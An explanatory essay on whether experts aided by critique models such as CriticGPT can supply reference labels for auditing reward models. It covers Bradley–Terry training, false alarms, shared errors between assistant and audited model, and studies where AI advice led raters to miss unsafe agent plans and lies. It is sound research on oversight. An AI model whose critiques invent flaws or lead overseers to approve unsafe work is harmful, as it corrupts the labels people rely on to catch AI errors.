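# Whether AI-assisted experts can serve as the reference standard for reward models

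## What a reference standard for a reward model is

A reward model is an AI model that scores the outputs of other AI models. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use that number to train language models (by making high-scoring responses more likely), to filter training data, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Errors in the scores carry over into the resulting models, data and answers, so auditors test reward models by comparing their scores with labels from people who know the subject. The labels that auditors treat as correct are the reference standard.

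Good labels are slow and difficult to produce. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers who were paid to review short pieces of AI-written code took a median of about fifty minutes per piece and still missed many of the bugs. One remedy is to have an AI tool look for errors first and show the expert what it found. Whether the resulting labels can still serve as a reference standard depends on what an audit needs from one.

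### How a reward model learns

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked programmers to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. Suppose a language model writes two answers. Answer A makes the path absolute and checks that the result starts with the characters `/safedir`. Answer B first resolves any symbolic links (file system entries that point to another location) and then checks that `/safedir` is one of the directories above the file.

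Answer A is insecure. The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` passes its check, and so does a link inside `/safedir` that points outside it. The mistake is easy to make, and ChatGPT made it on this question in an exchange that McAleese and colleagues published.

A labeller compares the two answers and marks B as chosen and A as rejected. Many such pairs make up the training data. The standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, takes a language model and adds a small output layer that yields one number, $r$, for each prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, then turns two scores into the probability that a labeller picks B:

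$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)}+e^{r(A)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the probability that B is preferred to A is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss $\log(1+e^{r(\text{rejected})-r(\text{chosen})})$, averaged over all pairs. For this pair, the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, it would be 1.31, and training would raise B's score and lower A's more strongly.

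The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is secure, only that it ranks above others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and not as an absolute measuring device. The loss also contains nothing about file systems, so if the labeller had liked A's brevity and overlooked the hole, training would have led the model to score A higher. Labellers do make such mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

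### How an audit works

To audit a reward model, an auditor collects fresh pairs of outputs and obtains a reference label for each pair, such as "B is better than A". The auditor runs the reward model on both outputs and checks whether the output labeled better got the higher score. The audited model's measured accuracy is the share of pairs on which its scores agree with the label, and guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 percent.

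Public benchmarks use variations of this plan. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one right response among three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25 percent. The best model tested averaged 84.1 percent across six domains. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of sixteen candidate answers on other tests. It predicted much less accurately how well a language model would perform after training against the reward model.

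The count is only as accurate as the reference standard's labels. Every disagreement counts as an error by the audited model, even when the label is wrong. When the model agrees with a wrong label, the item is a shared error, but it counts as a success.

### What a label can rest on

Some labels rest on a fact that anyone can check. For example, an auditor can test whether Answer A opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` by creating the file and running the function. Such a label is correct if it matches the result of the test. Similarly, Malik and colleagues used small programs to check whether responses followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

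It is harder to judge whether Answer B is secure in general, because nobody can run every attack. An expert reads the code and draws a conclusion using knowledge of how such checks have failed before. The correct label is then the one that the evidence best supports, and competent readers sometimes disagree about which one that is. Perry and colleagues had two raters grade programmers' answers to the `/safedir` task. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree), was 0.875 on security and 0.700 on whether the code did what the task asked. Where the raters disagreed, three of the paper's authors met and decided by majority. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is partly subjective and requires domain expertise.

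Suppose both answers were secure, but one came with two paragraphs of explanation and the other was only code. Which is better depends on what the reader wants. The label is then a value judgment, and two reasonable labellers may disagree about it. It can be "correct" only in the sense that it fits the preferences of a stated group or an adopted policy.

Benchmarks draw on all of these. According to a table in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), JudgeBench takes its labels from verifiable correctness, MT-Bench from a majority of human votes, and PPE from verifiable correctness together with a single human's judgment.

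How easy it is to check whether AI help improved a label depends on what the label is based on. When a test can settle the matter, a researcher can give the tool to some experts but not others and see whose labels come closer to the test results. McAleese and colleagues created such cases by paying contractors to insert bugs, a kind of planted error, into AI-written code, so they knew what a reviewer should find. When a label is based on an expert's reading of the evidence, the same comparison requires a better expert or an outcome that arrives later. For a value judgment, the comparison may be impossible, because if the tool changes an expert's mind, there may be no way to tell whether it informed the expert or merely persuaded them.

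### The four parties

An audit without AI help involves the model that wrote the outputs, the audited model and the expert. An audit with AI help also involves an assistant, meaning any AI tool whose output the expert sees before giving a label. An assisted expert is someone with relevant knowledge who labels after seeing an assistant's output.

One common kind of assistant is the critique model, which writes comments pointing out possible errors. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built one called CriticGPT. Its comment on the flawed `/safedir` answer identified the check on the opening characters as insecure, mentioned both the links and the similarly named directories, and recommended Python's `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust.

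The comment is right about the flaw, but the function it names fixes only half of it. `commonpath` compares paths as text, so it rejects `/safedir_old` but still accepts the link unless the program resolves links first. If an Answer C applied `commonpath` to an unresolved path, an expert who relied on the comment might well approve it. That would be a miss, which is a real error left unmarked. A false alarm is an error reported where there is none. Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, so that the expert does worse than without it.

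Any two of the four parties may have a history in common.

- The writing model and the audited model often descend from the same base model, and for a good reason: Malik and colleagues found that training went markedly worse when the reward model came from a different lineage.
- The writing model and the assistant may be siblings, as ChatGPT and CriticGPT were in OpenAI's study, where both started from one checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training).
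- The expert may belong to the workforce whose ratings shaped the writing model, and OpenAI did draw its reviewers from the pool it used for training ChatGPT.
- The audited model and the assistant may share a base or training data; OpenAI's reward models started from that same checkpoint too.
- The comparisons that trained the audited model may have come from the expert, or from colleagues who followed the same instructions.
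- The expert reads what the assistant writes, and developers may have trained the assistant to earn high ratings from people like that expert.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favoured models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model, and that this bias was stronger when the relation was closer. The bias score averaged 23.6 percent when the judge had produced the text, 8.9 percent when another model in the same series had, and 2.8 percent when the text came from a different series of the same family.

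### Two demands on a reference standard

The term "reference standard" comes from medical research, where researchers compare new tests with established ones. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, define it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition being tested for. They reserve "gold standard" for an error-free reference standard. In reward-model research, "gold" usually means only the best labels available.

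A reference standard that contains errors can still be useful if its errors are rare and independent of the audited model's errors. Independence means that the audited model is just as likely to be wrong on items the reference standard mislabels as on other items. If the reference standard errs on 5 percent of items and the audited model errs on 20 percent, we would expect both to err on about 1 percent of items if their errors were independent. Error correlation is the degree to which the actual overlap exceeds this expected overlap.

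The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, a checklist for judging studies of medical tests, has a question close to each demand. One is whether the reference standard is likely to classify the condition correctly. Another is whether the people who interpreted it did so without knowing the result of the test under study. Cohen and colleagues explain that assessors who know that result may let it guide them, which inflates the test's measured accuracy, especially when interpretation is subjective.

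Hiding the audited model's score from the expert does not guarantee that the expert's judgment is independent of the model's. If the expert's assistant is built on the same base model as the audited model, its comments may reveal much about the score. Even two judges who have no contact can be misled by the same deceptive item.

Assistance may therefore help meet one demand while making the other harder to meet. An expert with a critique model catches more errors but also raises some false alarms, and the overall error rate may well fall. But the remaining errors reflect the assistant's weaknesses as well as the expert's. They are concentrated where the assistant missed a problem or was wrong, as with the link in Answer C. An audited model built from the same base may score C highly because it has the same gap, and the audit then counts the shared error as agreement. McAleese and colleagues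 concede a version of this point, noting that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

The harm isn't inevitable. Reward models learn from human labels, so unaided experts may already make some of the same errors, and an assistant with unrelated weaknesses could help them avoid some of those errors.

### How OSReward's annotators reached their verdicts

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is a current example of careful labelling without an AI assistant. The benchmark tests reward models that judge computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate websites and applications by clicking and typing. Each item is one agent run, with its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. The label records whether the run was judged to have accomplished its task.

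Annotators wrote about 1,500 candidate tasks, of which about 800 passed screening by their peers. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out these tasks. An automatic filter removed runs that failed for technical reasons, such as network errors or websites that blocked bots, leaving 1,128 runs.

Six graduate students in computer science did the labelling. For each run, three of them independently read the whole record, judged the run and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75 percent of the runs, and those verdicts stood. Two senior researchers then reviewed the other 282 runs together and decided each one by discussion. Discarding 109 runs with quality problems left 1,019, of which 440 were successes and 579 were failures. The labelling took roughly 800 hours of human work, including a later check of the hardest cases.

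Annotators could use AI tools to brainstorm tasks, and the automatic filter determined which runs people saw. Sun and colleagues describe no model that suggested verdicts to annotators or flagged runs for the second review. Disagreement among the annotators triggered that review.

Some of the labels are still wrong. When reviewers re-examined 373 runs to assemble a harder subset, they found 18 plainly wrong labels, nearly 5 percent. Most of those 373 runs were contested, so the error rate is probably lower elsewhere, but most unanimous verdicts were never rechecked, and a mistake made by all three annotators would have remained. The definition of "correct" is also partly a convention, because an agent fails if it gives the right answer from memory without confirming it in the environment.

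Human errors are not necessarily independent of machine errors just because the annotators worked without an assistant. The accuracy of the best of 27 AI judges fell from 89.7 to 69.7 percent on the harder subset, which came mostly from runs on which the annotators had disagreed. Some of that drop is by design, because the selection also raised the share of failed runs, which AI judges tend to accept. But a failed run can mislead both people and models when its record reads like a finished task.

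Other benchmarks give models a much larger role. Malik and colleagues had two language models label their factuality items separately and kept the items on which both agreed, with spot checks by hand. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three AI judges, none of which had produced any of the runs, scored each run before human validation. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) took its preference labels from the scores of two AI judges and had three PhD annotators verify them, but it raises the concern that testing language models on such labels could be circular. An audit with assisted experts falls between these designs and OSReward's, because a person gives every verdict but sees a model's findings first.

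## What critique models add to error detection, and the false alarms they cause

Experts who see a critique model's findings before judging outputs will usually mark more of them as flawed. Some of these extra marks are wrong, so the labels improve only if enough of them are right. Researchers have much better data on the errors that assistance uncovers than on the sound outputs it leads people to reject.

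The first substantial evidence came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022). They trained a language model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles, then asked labellers to list everything wrong with a summary. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques listed about 50 percent more flaws than those who saw none.

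Because a longer list of critiques isn't necessarily a better one, some of the summary writers deliberately hid a flaw and recorded what it was. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The writers also judged the labellers' other critiques and considered a similar share valid, 71 percent with help and 73 percent without. But assisted labellers wrote more critiques. They produced 0.96 valid critiques per answer and unaided labellers produced 0.62, which implies roughly 0.39 and 0.23 invalid critiques. Assisted labellers therefore raised about 70 percent more false alarms per answer.

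### How OpenAI built CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Contractors planted bugs in answers that ChatGPT had written and, for each bug, wrote the explanation a reviewer would have given after catching it. OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. It didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find.

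The known bug makes critiques easier to rate. A contractor who reads an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code may be unable to tell whether it is right, and may not notice what the critique left out. With a description of the planted bug, the contractor can at least check whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed much more often on this than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

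After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug description. The contractor rated each critique on seven-point scales for whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. A reward model then learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT was therefore trained using a reward model, which was itself trained on the judgments of people who mostly had a known bug to check against.

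The last step is a search at the time of use. Every comment in a critique starts by quoting a passage of the answer. The search forces the critic to begin a new quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, and repeats this for four rounds. That gives 28 candidate critiques, four from the first round and eight from each later one. The search picks the candidate with the highest value of

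$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $\lambda$ is a length modifier that the developer sets. Suppose a critique with three comments scores 1.2, and a version with a doubtful fourth comment scores 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.5 to 1.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.7. Raising $\lambda$ thus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more spurious claims. In the main tests the setting gave about four quoted passages per critique. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best labels, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data, with critics in use, at each one.

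CriticGPT's full response to the insecure `/safedir` answer identified the real hole in the path check, but it also contained a false alarm: that opening files only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Read-only access is a good default for a function that returns a file, and is if anything safer. The false alarm does little harm here because the answer deserves a bad mark anyway. But the same comment would apply to a secure answer that opens files the same way, and an expert who took it seriously there would reject sound code.

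### What the reviewers gained

The human reviewers were competent but not specialists. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and declined only 4 percent of tasks. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because their reviews were short, then because they didn't know particular libraries, and then because some bugs were difficult. The researchers have no doubt that better human reviewers exist. An auditor who hires them should expect a smaller gain from assistance than this study found.

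Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63 percent of cases on naturally occurring errors. The lower figure is more relevant to an audit, but the natural errors were ones that a human rater had already caught in ChatGPT's output, so they were easier to spot and less severe than the inserted bugs. Neither set represents the natural errors that people overlook, which are the main reason for wanting an assistant.

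To study assistance, the researchers filled in contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's critiques and let the contractors edit them. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their rate of nitpicks and false alarms fell between that of contractors working alone and that of CriticGPT. The editing records show that contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. This may explain both results, since deleting comments can remove false alarms without catching any errors that CriticGPT missed.

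A list of problems also doesn't settle which of two answers is better, and OpenAI has twice tested whether critiques help people decide. Saunders and colleagues compared assisted labellers' choices with the pooled choices of five unaided people. Critiques written by humans improved accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within noise. McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard contest problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had twenty minutes to pick the passing solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques gave them no significant help.

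McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they sampled very many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt. They also used an early critic without the search step. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a repeat could well give a different result. Still, these two experiments are the closest to an auditor's task, and in both the clear gain seen in written comments did not appear in the choices.

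### The answers rated "flawless"

One widely cited result seems to show that AI assistance exposes errors that human labelling missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had marked "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

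The critic's selection of answers could account for the whole difference between 6 percent and 24 percent, because only the 24 percent is limited to answers the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, and these included every answer a second reader would have marked down unaided, then 24 percent of the flagged answers would get poor ratings even if nobody read a critique. The two figures therefore don't show that critiques quadrupled the detection of hidden errors.

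The contractors who reviewed the flagged answers also read the critic's complaints. Some surely saw a real flaw they would otherwise have missed. Others may have accepted a plausible complaint about a good answer, as people do with wrong advice in other settings. The 24 percent includes both cases. The contractors didn't accept every complaint, though, because in the other 76 percent of cases they didn't think it justified a much lower rating.

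Two additional groups of reviewers would have separated these effects. If other contractors had reviewed the flagged answers without the critiques, their rate of poor ratings would have shown the effect of the critic's selection alone. Specialists with plenty of time could have checked the problems that the assisted contractors accepted and counted how many were real. Without these groups, the result is good evidence that a critic can identify answers worth rechecking, but it shows little about how accurately people judge those answers after reading the critiques.

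### Code review since 2025

AI code review has since become routine, and its developers have had to decide how many false alarms they can afford. Two measures are standard. Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI released with its Codex programming agent. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop reading a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making, on their account, if it does more good than harm on average. If it is right with probability $q$, saves $S$ when right, costs $V$ to check and does damage $A$ when wrong, its expected value is

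$$q \times S - V - (1-q) \times A$$

Suppose a missed bug would waste ten hours, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes five hours on top of the check. On average, a comment that is 80 percent likely to be right saves six hours, while one that is 30 percent likely to be right loses an hour and a half.

Precision and recall can sometimes improve together. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of code, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further. Developers can still choose whether the improved reviewer reports every possible problem or only high-confidence ones.

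Trębacz and colleagues make an exception for automatic checks that supply the reward during training, which may be over-sensitive because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. An assistant for auditors differs from both these checks and a tool for developers. Its false alarms don't annoy busy developers, but each one that the expert accepts becomes a wrong label. An assistant that flags few problems can also mislead the expert, who may take the absence of flags as approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn of this in their own setting, where teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

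At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7 percent of the tool's comments, and over 80 percent of reactions to its comments are positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of its tool's findings as incorrect. These figures come from real use, but none of them measures precision. An author may make a harmless change to close a discussion, or postpone a fix for a real bug. Anthropic's count also leaves out wrong findings that nobody marks.

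Careful human checking is hard too. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled that the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired for its evaluation struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, she had dismissed a comment on her own code and discovered only after an hour of investigating that the comment was correct. Experts in an audit are nearly always reading somebody else's work, so some of what they reject as false alarms will be real errors.

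A review system can also write mostly useful comments while missing most bugs, so the quality of its comments doesn't show how much it misses. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 changes to open-source software, each known to have introduced a bug. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 percent, although AI judges classed 78 percent of its comments as useful.

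A higher figure comes from Sashiko, Roman Gushchin's system for reviewing proposed changes to the Linux kernel. LWN's notice *The Sashiko patch-review system* reports that it found 53 percent of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. The sample includes only bugs that got into the kernel, so the human score is zero by construction, and bugs that people caught in review are excluded. The figure does show that an assistant can find errors that experts overlook, which OpenAI's "natural" set could not show. Sashiko's documentation estimates from limited manual checks that false positives are well within 20 percent, and that most of them are debatable cases.

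The way a developer asks for criticism may cause false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether solutions to more than 700 programming tasks met the requirements, using one correct and one buggy solution per task. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. Most of those models are now old, and the rates have probably fallen, but the concern still applies to critique models because their job is to explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues' critic had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and CriticGPT's search forces it to start another comment.

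### What 45 scientists thought of AI criticisms

Tests can confirm bugs in code, but for work that only a specialist can judge, the best evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Kim, Yoon and colleagues collected the published peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI agents review the same manuscripts. The agents could read the supplementary files and code and search the web. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews, on papers in their own subfields.

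The scientist first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. If a correct criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist judged whether it came with enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
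|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human on each paper, but their correct points were more important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models are indistinguishable from the top-rated human. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues regard this as a handicap for the AI, but it may just as well have helped by giving the AI reviewers a reason to leave out minor points.

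About 26 percent of the agents' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the paper, and 82 percent of these were correct. However, a second AI reviewer would add less than a second human. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21 percent of the pairs made the same point about the same passage, compared with about 3 percent for two human reviewers.

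The scientists' explanations of what was wrong with AI criticisms are as useful as the rates. They most often complained that the models didn't know a field's customs. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, and the expert replied that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another frequent error was claiming that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality study had ignored a known bias in its climate models, although the manuscript gives an equation to correct for it. Any attentive reader can catch the second kind of error by finding the passage, but catching the first requires knowledge of the field, so an audit that pairs an assistant with a generalist is unlikely to catch it.

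These rates are uncertain. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed about whether 14 percent of them were correct, a disagreement rate as large as GPT-5.2's error rate. Even if 86 percent of criticisms are correct, a review with four criticisms has about a 45 percent chance of containing at least one incorrect one, assuming that mistakes are independent. Whether an incorrect criticism makes the label wrong depends on whether the expert believes it and considers it serious.

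A critique model can raise more of the problems that experts find without becoming less precise. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from the study, using an AI grader in place of the scientists. When limited to five points, GPT-5.4 reached 94 percent precision but raised only 27 percent of the best human criticisms. When allowed up to fifteen, it raised 42 percent of them with 95 percent precision.

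### When better detection makes the labels worse

Suppose an auditor wants labels for 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain a serious error. Working alone, experts catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 2 percent of the sound outputs. With an assistant, they catch 80 percent and wrongly reject 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but an increase this large in the share of errors caught would look like a major success in most of the studies above.

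| | Unaided experts | Assisted experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (among 100 flawed outputs) | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms (among 900 sound outputs) | 18 | 72 |
| Wrong labels in total | 68 | 92 |

With AI assistance, the experts miss 30 fewer errors but raise 54 more false alarms, so their labels become less accurate overall. A flawless reward model would score 93.2 percent against the unaided labels and 90.8 percent against the assisted ones.

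To find the break-even point, let $p$ be the share of outputs with a serious error, $\Delta D$ the gain in the detection rate and $\Delta F$ the rise in the false-alarm rate. Assistance removes $p \times \Delta D$ wrong labels per output and adds $(1-p) \times \Delta F$. The number of wrong labels therefore falls only if

$$p \times \Delta D > (1-p) \times \Delta F$$

In the example, the left side is $0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.030$ and the right side is $0.9 \times 0.06 = 0.054$, so the condition fails. With this gain in detection, it would hold only if the assisted experts' false-alarm rate stayed below about 5.3 percent. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the condition holds whenever more than one output in six is flawed. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 outputs had errors, assistance would reduce the wrong labels from 164 to 116.

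Put more simply, the same condition requires more than half of the additional rejections to be right. Here the assistant leads experts to reject 84 more outputs, of which 30 (36 percent) are flawed, so the experts would have produced better labels without help. An auditor who looked only at the assisted experts' overall precision would miss this, because 80 of their 152 rejections, a majority, are right.

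This is why results from collections of buggy code transfer poorly to an audit. If every output contains an error, $p$ is 1, the right side of the inequality is zero, and any gain in detection counts as an improvement. A false alarm can even help, because an expert who rejects a flawed answer over a nonexistent error still labels it correctly. CriticGPT's main evaluations used code with known bugs, so they provide evidence about $\Delta D$ but not about how often an assisted expert would reject a correct answer.

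The calculation also treats every wrong label as equally bad. That suits an auditor who wants an accuracy figure, but someone screening for dangerous code may care more about misses. If a miss is $w$ times as bad as a false alarm, the left side becomes $w \times p \times \Delta D$, and in the example assistance does more good than harm once $w$ exceeds 1.8. When experts compare two answers, an imaginary flaw can reverse the label only if it is attributed to the better answer.

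The benefit depends on how common errors are, so an auditor can use assistance selectively. McAleese and colleagues found that when they prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs come from a type of task known to be error-prone and contain 60 of the 100 errors. If experts use the assistant only on those 200, and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, they produce about 58 wrong labels, compared with 68 without any help and 92 with help on everything.

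## How AI advice changes the errors experts make

The break-even condition models an assistant's effect as a change in two rates, detections and false alarms, across a whole set of outputs. But an expert's chance of error on any single output depends heavily on whether the assistant is right about it. If good advice removes about as many errors as bad advice adds, average accuracy hardly changes, but the experts are now wrong about different outputs.

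### Accuracy where the assistant is right and where it is wrong

Suppose an assistant gets a share $a$ of the items right. Let $q_1$ be the experts' accuracy on those items and $q_0$ their accuracy on the items the assistant gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

$$a \times q_1 + (1-a) \times q_0$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, the assistant labels 900 correctly. Working alone, experts label 85 percent of those 900 correctly and 60 percent of the other 100, for a total of 825 correct labels. With the assistant, they label 90 percent of the 900 correctly but only 30 percent of the other 100, for a total of 840. Their overall accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, but they correct half as many of the assistant's errors. If they had gained only 30 correct labels on the 900, instead of 45, their overall accuracy would not have changed.

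The better the assistant, the less overall accuracy shows about whether experts catch its errors. With an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, the experts in this example could accept every one of its errors and lose only 0.6 points of overall accuracy. That would be a good tradeoff for many purposes, but not for auditing a reward model that shares the assistant's weaknesses, because the corrections the experts failed to make are the labels that would have exposed the reward model's errors.

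Items that an assistant gets wrong are often hard for people too, so unaided experts usually do worse on them. A low $q_0$ is therefore not enough to show over-reliance. To isolate the effect of the advice, a researcher has to record the assistant's answer to every item, show it to some people and hide it from others, and compare $q_0$ between the groups. Several of the best-known studies of wrong advice lack that comparison.

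### Crowd workers corrected fewer of the model's errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues compared people with and without assistance on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Many of the tasks resemble AI oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a language model is lying. The 416 raters were crowd workers from the recruitment platform Prolific. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

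The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In the first, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage raters from just picking the one the model was most confident in. In the second, called iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

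| Condition | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Shi and colleagues report gains of 7.3 and 11.5 points where the model was right; the rounded levels in the table follow from their other figures. Overall accuracy, in the last column, changed little, falling by 0.8 points with candidate answers and rising by 2.0 with subtasks. But the raters lost about two-fifths of their ability to correct the model. Working alone, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items. When they could see Sonnet's suggestions, that share fell to about 7 percent.

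Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unaided raters judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe agent plans correctly. Raters' group verdicts were correct for 81.2 percent with candidate answers and 84.9 percent with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose. Unlike a critique model, an assistant that proposes verdicts can lead people to approve unsafe plans, so its typical harm may be missed problems rather than false alarms.

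Offering alternatives did little to help raters on the lie-detection items. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was correct, raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one only 11 percent of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Either the top-ranked answer came with the most convincing rationale, or people and the model tend to choose the same wrong answers. With the subtask method, the problem was that Gemini often left people little to decide. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5 percent of sessions.

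The results varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. This is probably because neither assistant could search the web, while the versions of the models that supplied the comparison answers could on the two factual datasets. "Where the model was wrong" therefore refers to the model's separate answer, which sometimes differed from the advice on a rater's screen.

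Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so they describe the differences as observational. Only eleven people supplied the unaided judgments on all 640 agent plans. Each method used a different model, so the effects of the method and the model can't be separated. Still, differences in rater quality are unlikely to explain the main pattern. Weaker raters would have done worse on both kinds of item, but the assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong.

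The researchers also report two errors in their own data handling that could have misled them and that an auditor could easily repeat. First, they counted older judgments without a condition label as unaided, which gave the unaided group about seven votes per factual question against three for the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance appeared harmful for a reason unrelated to the advice. Second, on the cultural questions, a script discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers without warning because people had typed them in an unexpected format. The assisted interface allowed almost no such variation, and this difference alone produced most of the subtask method's apparent advantage.

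*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested crowd workers on questions where GPT-5-mini had little confidence. When they were shown the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. The questions the model got right were little more than a third of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, so people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by learning to reject wrong ones.

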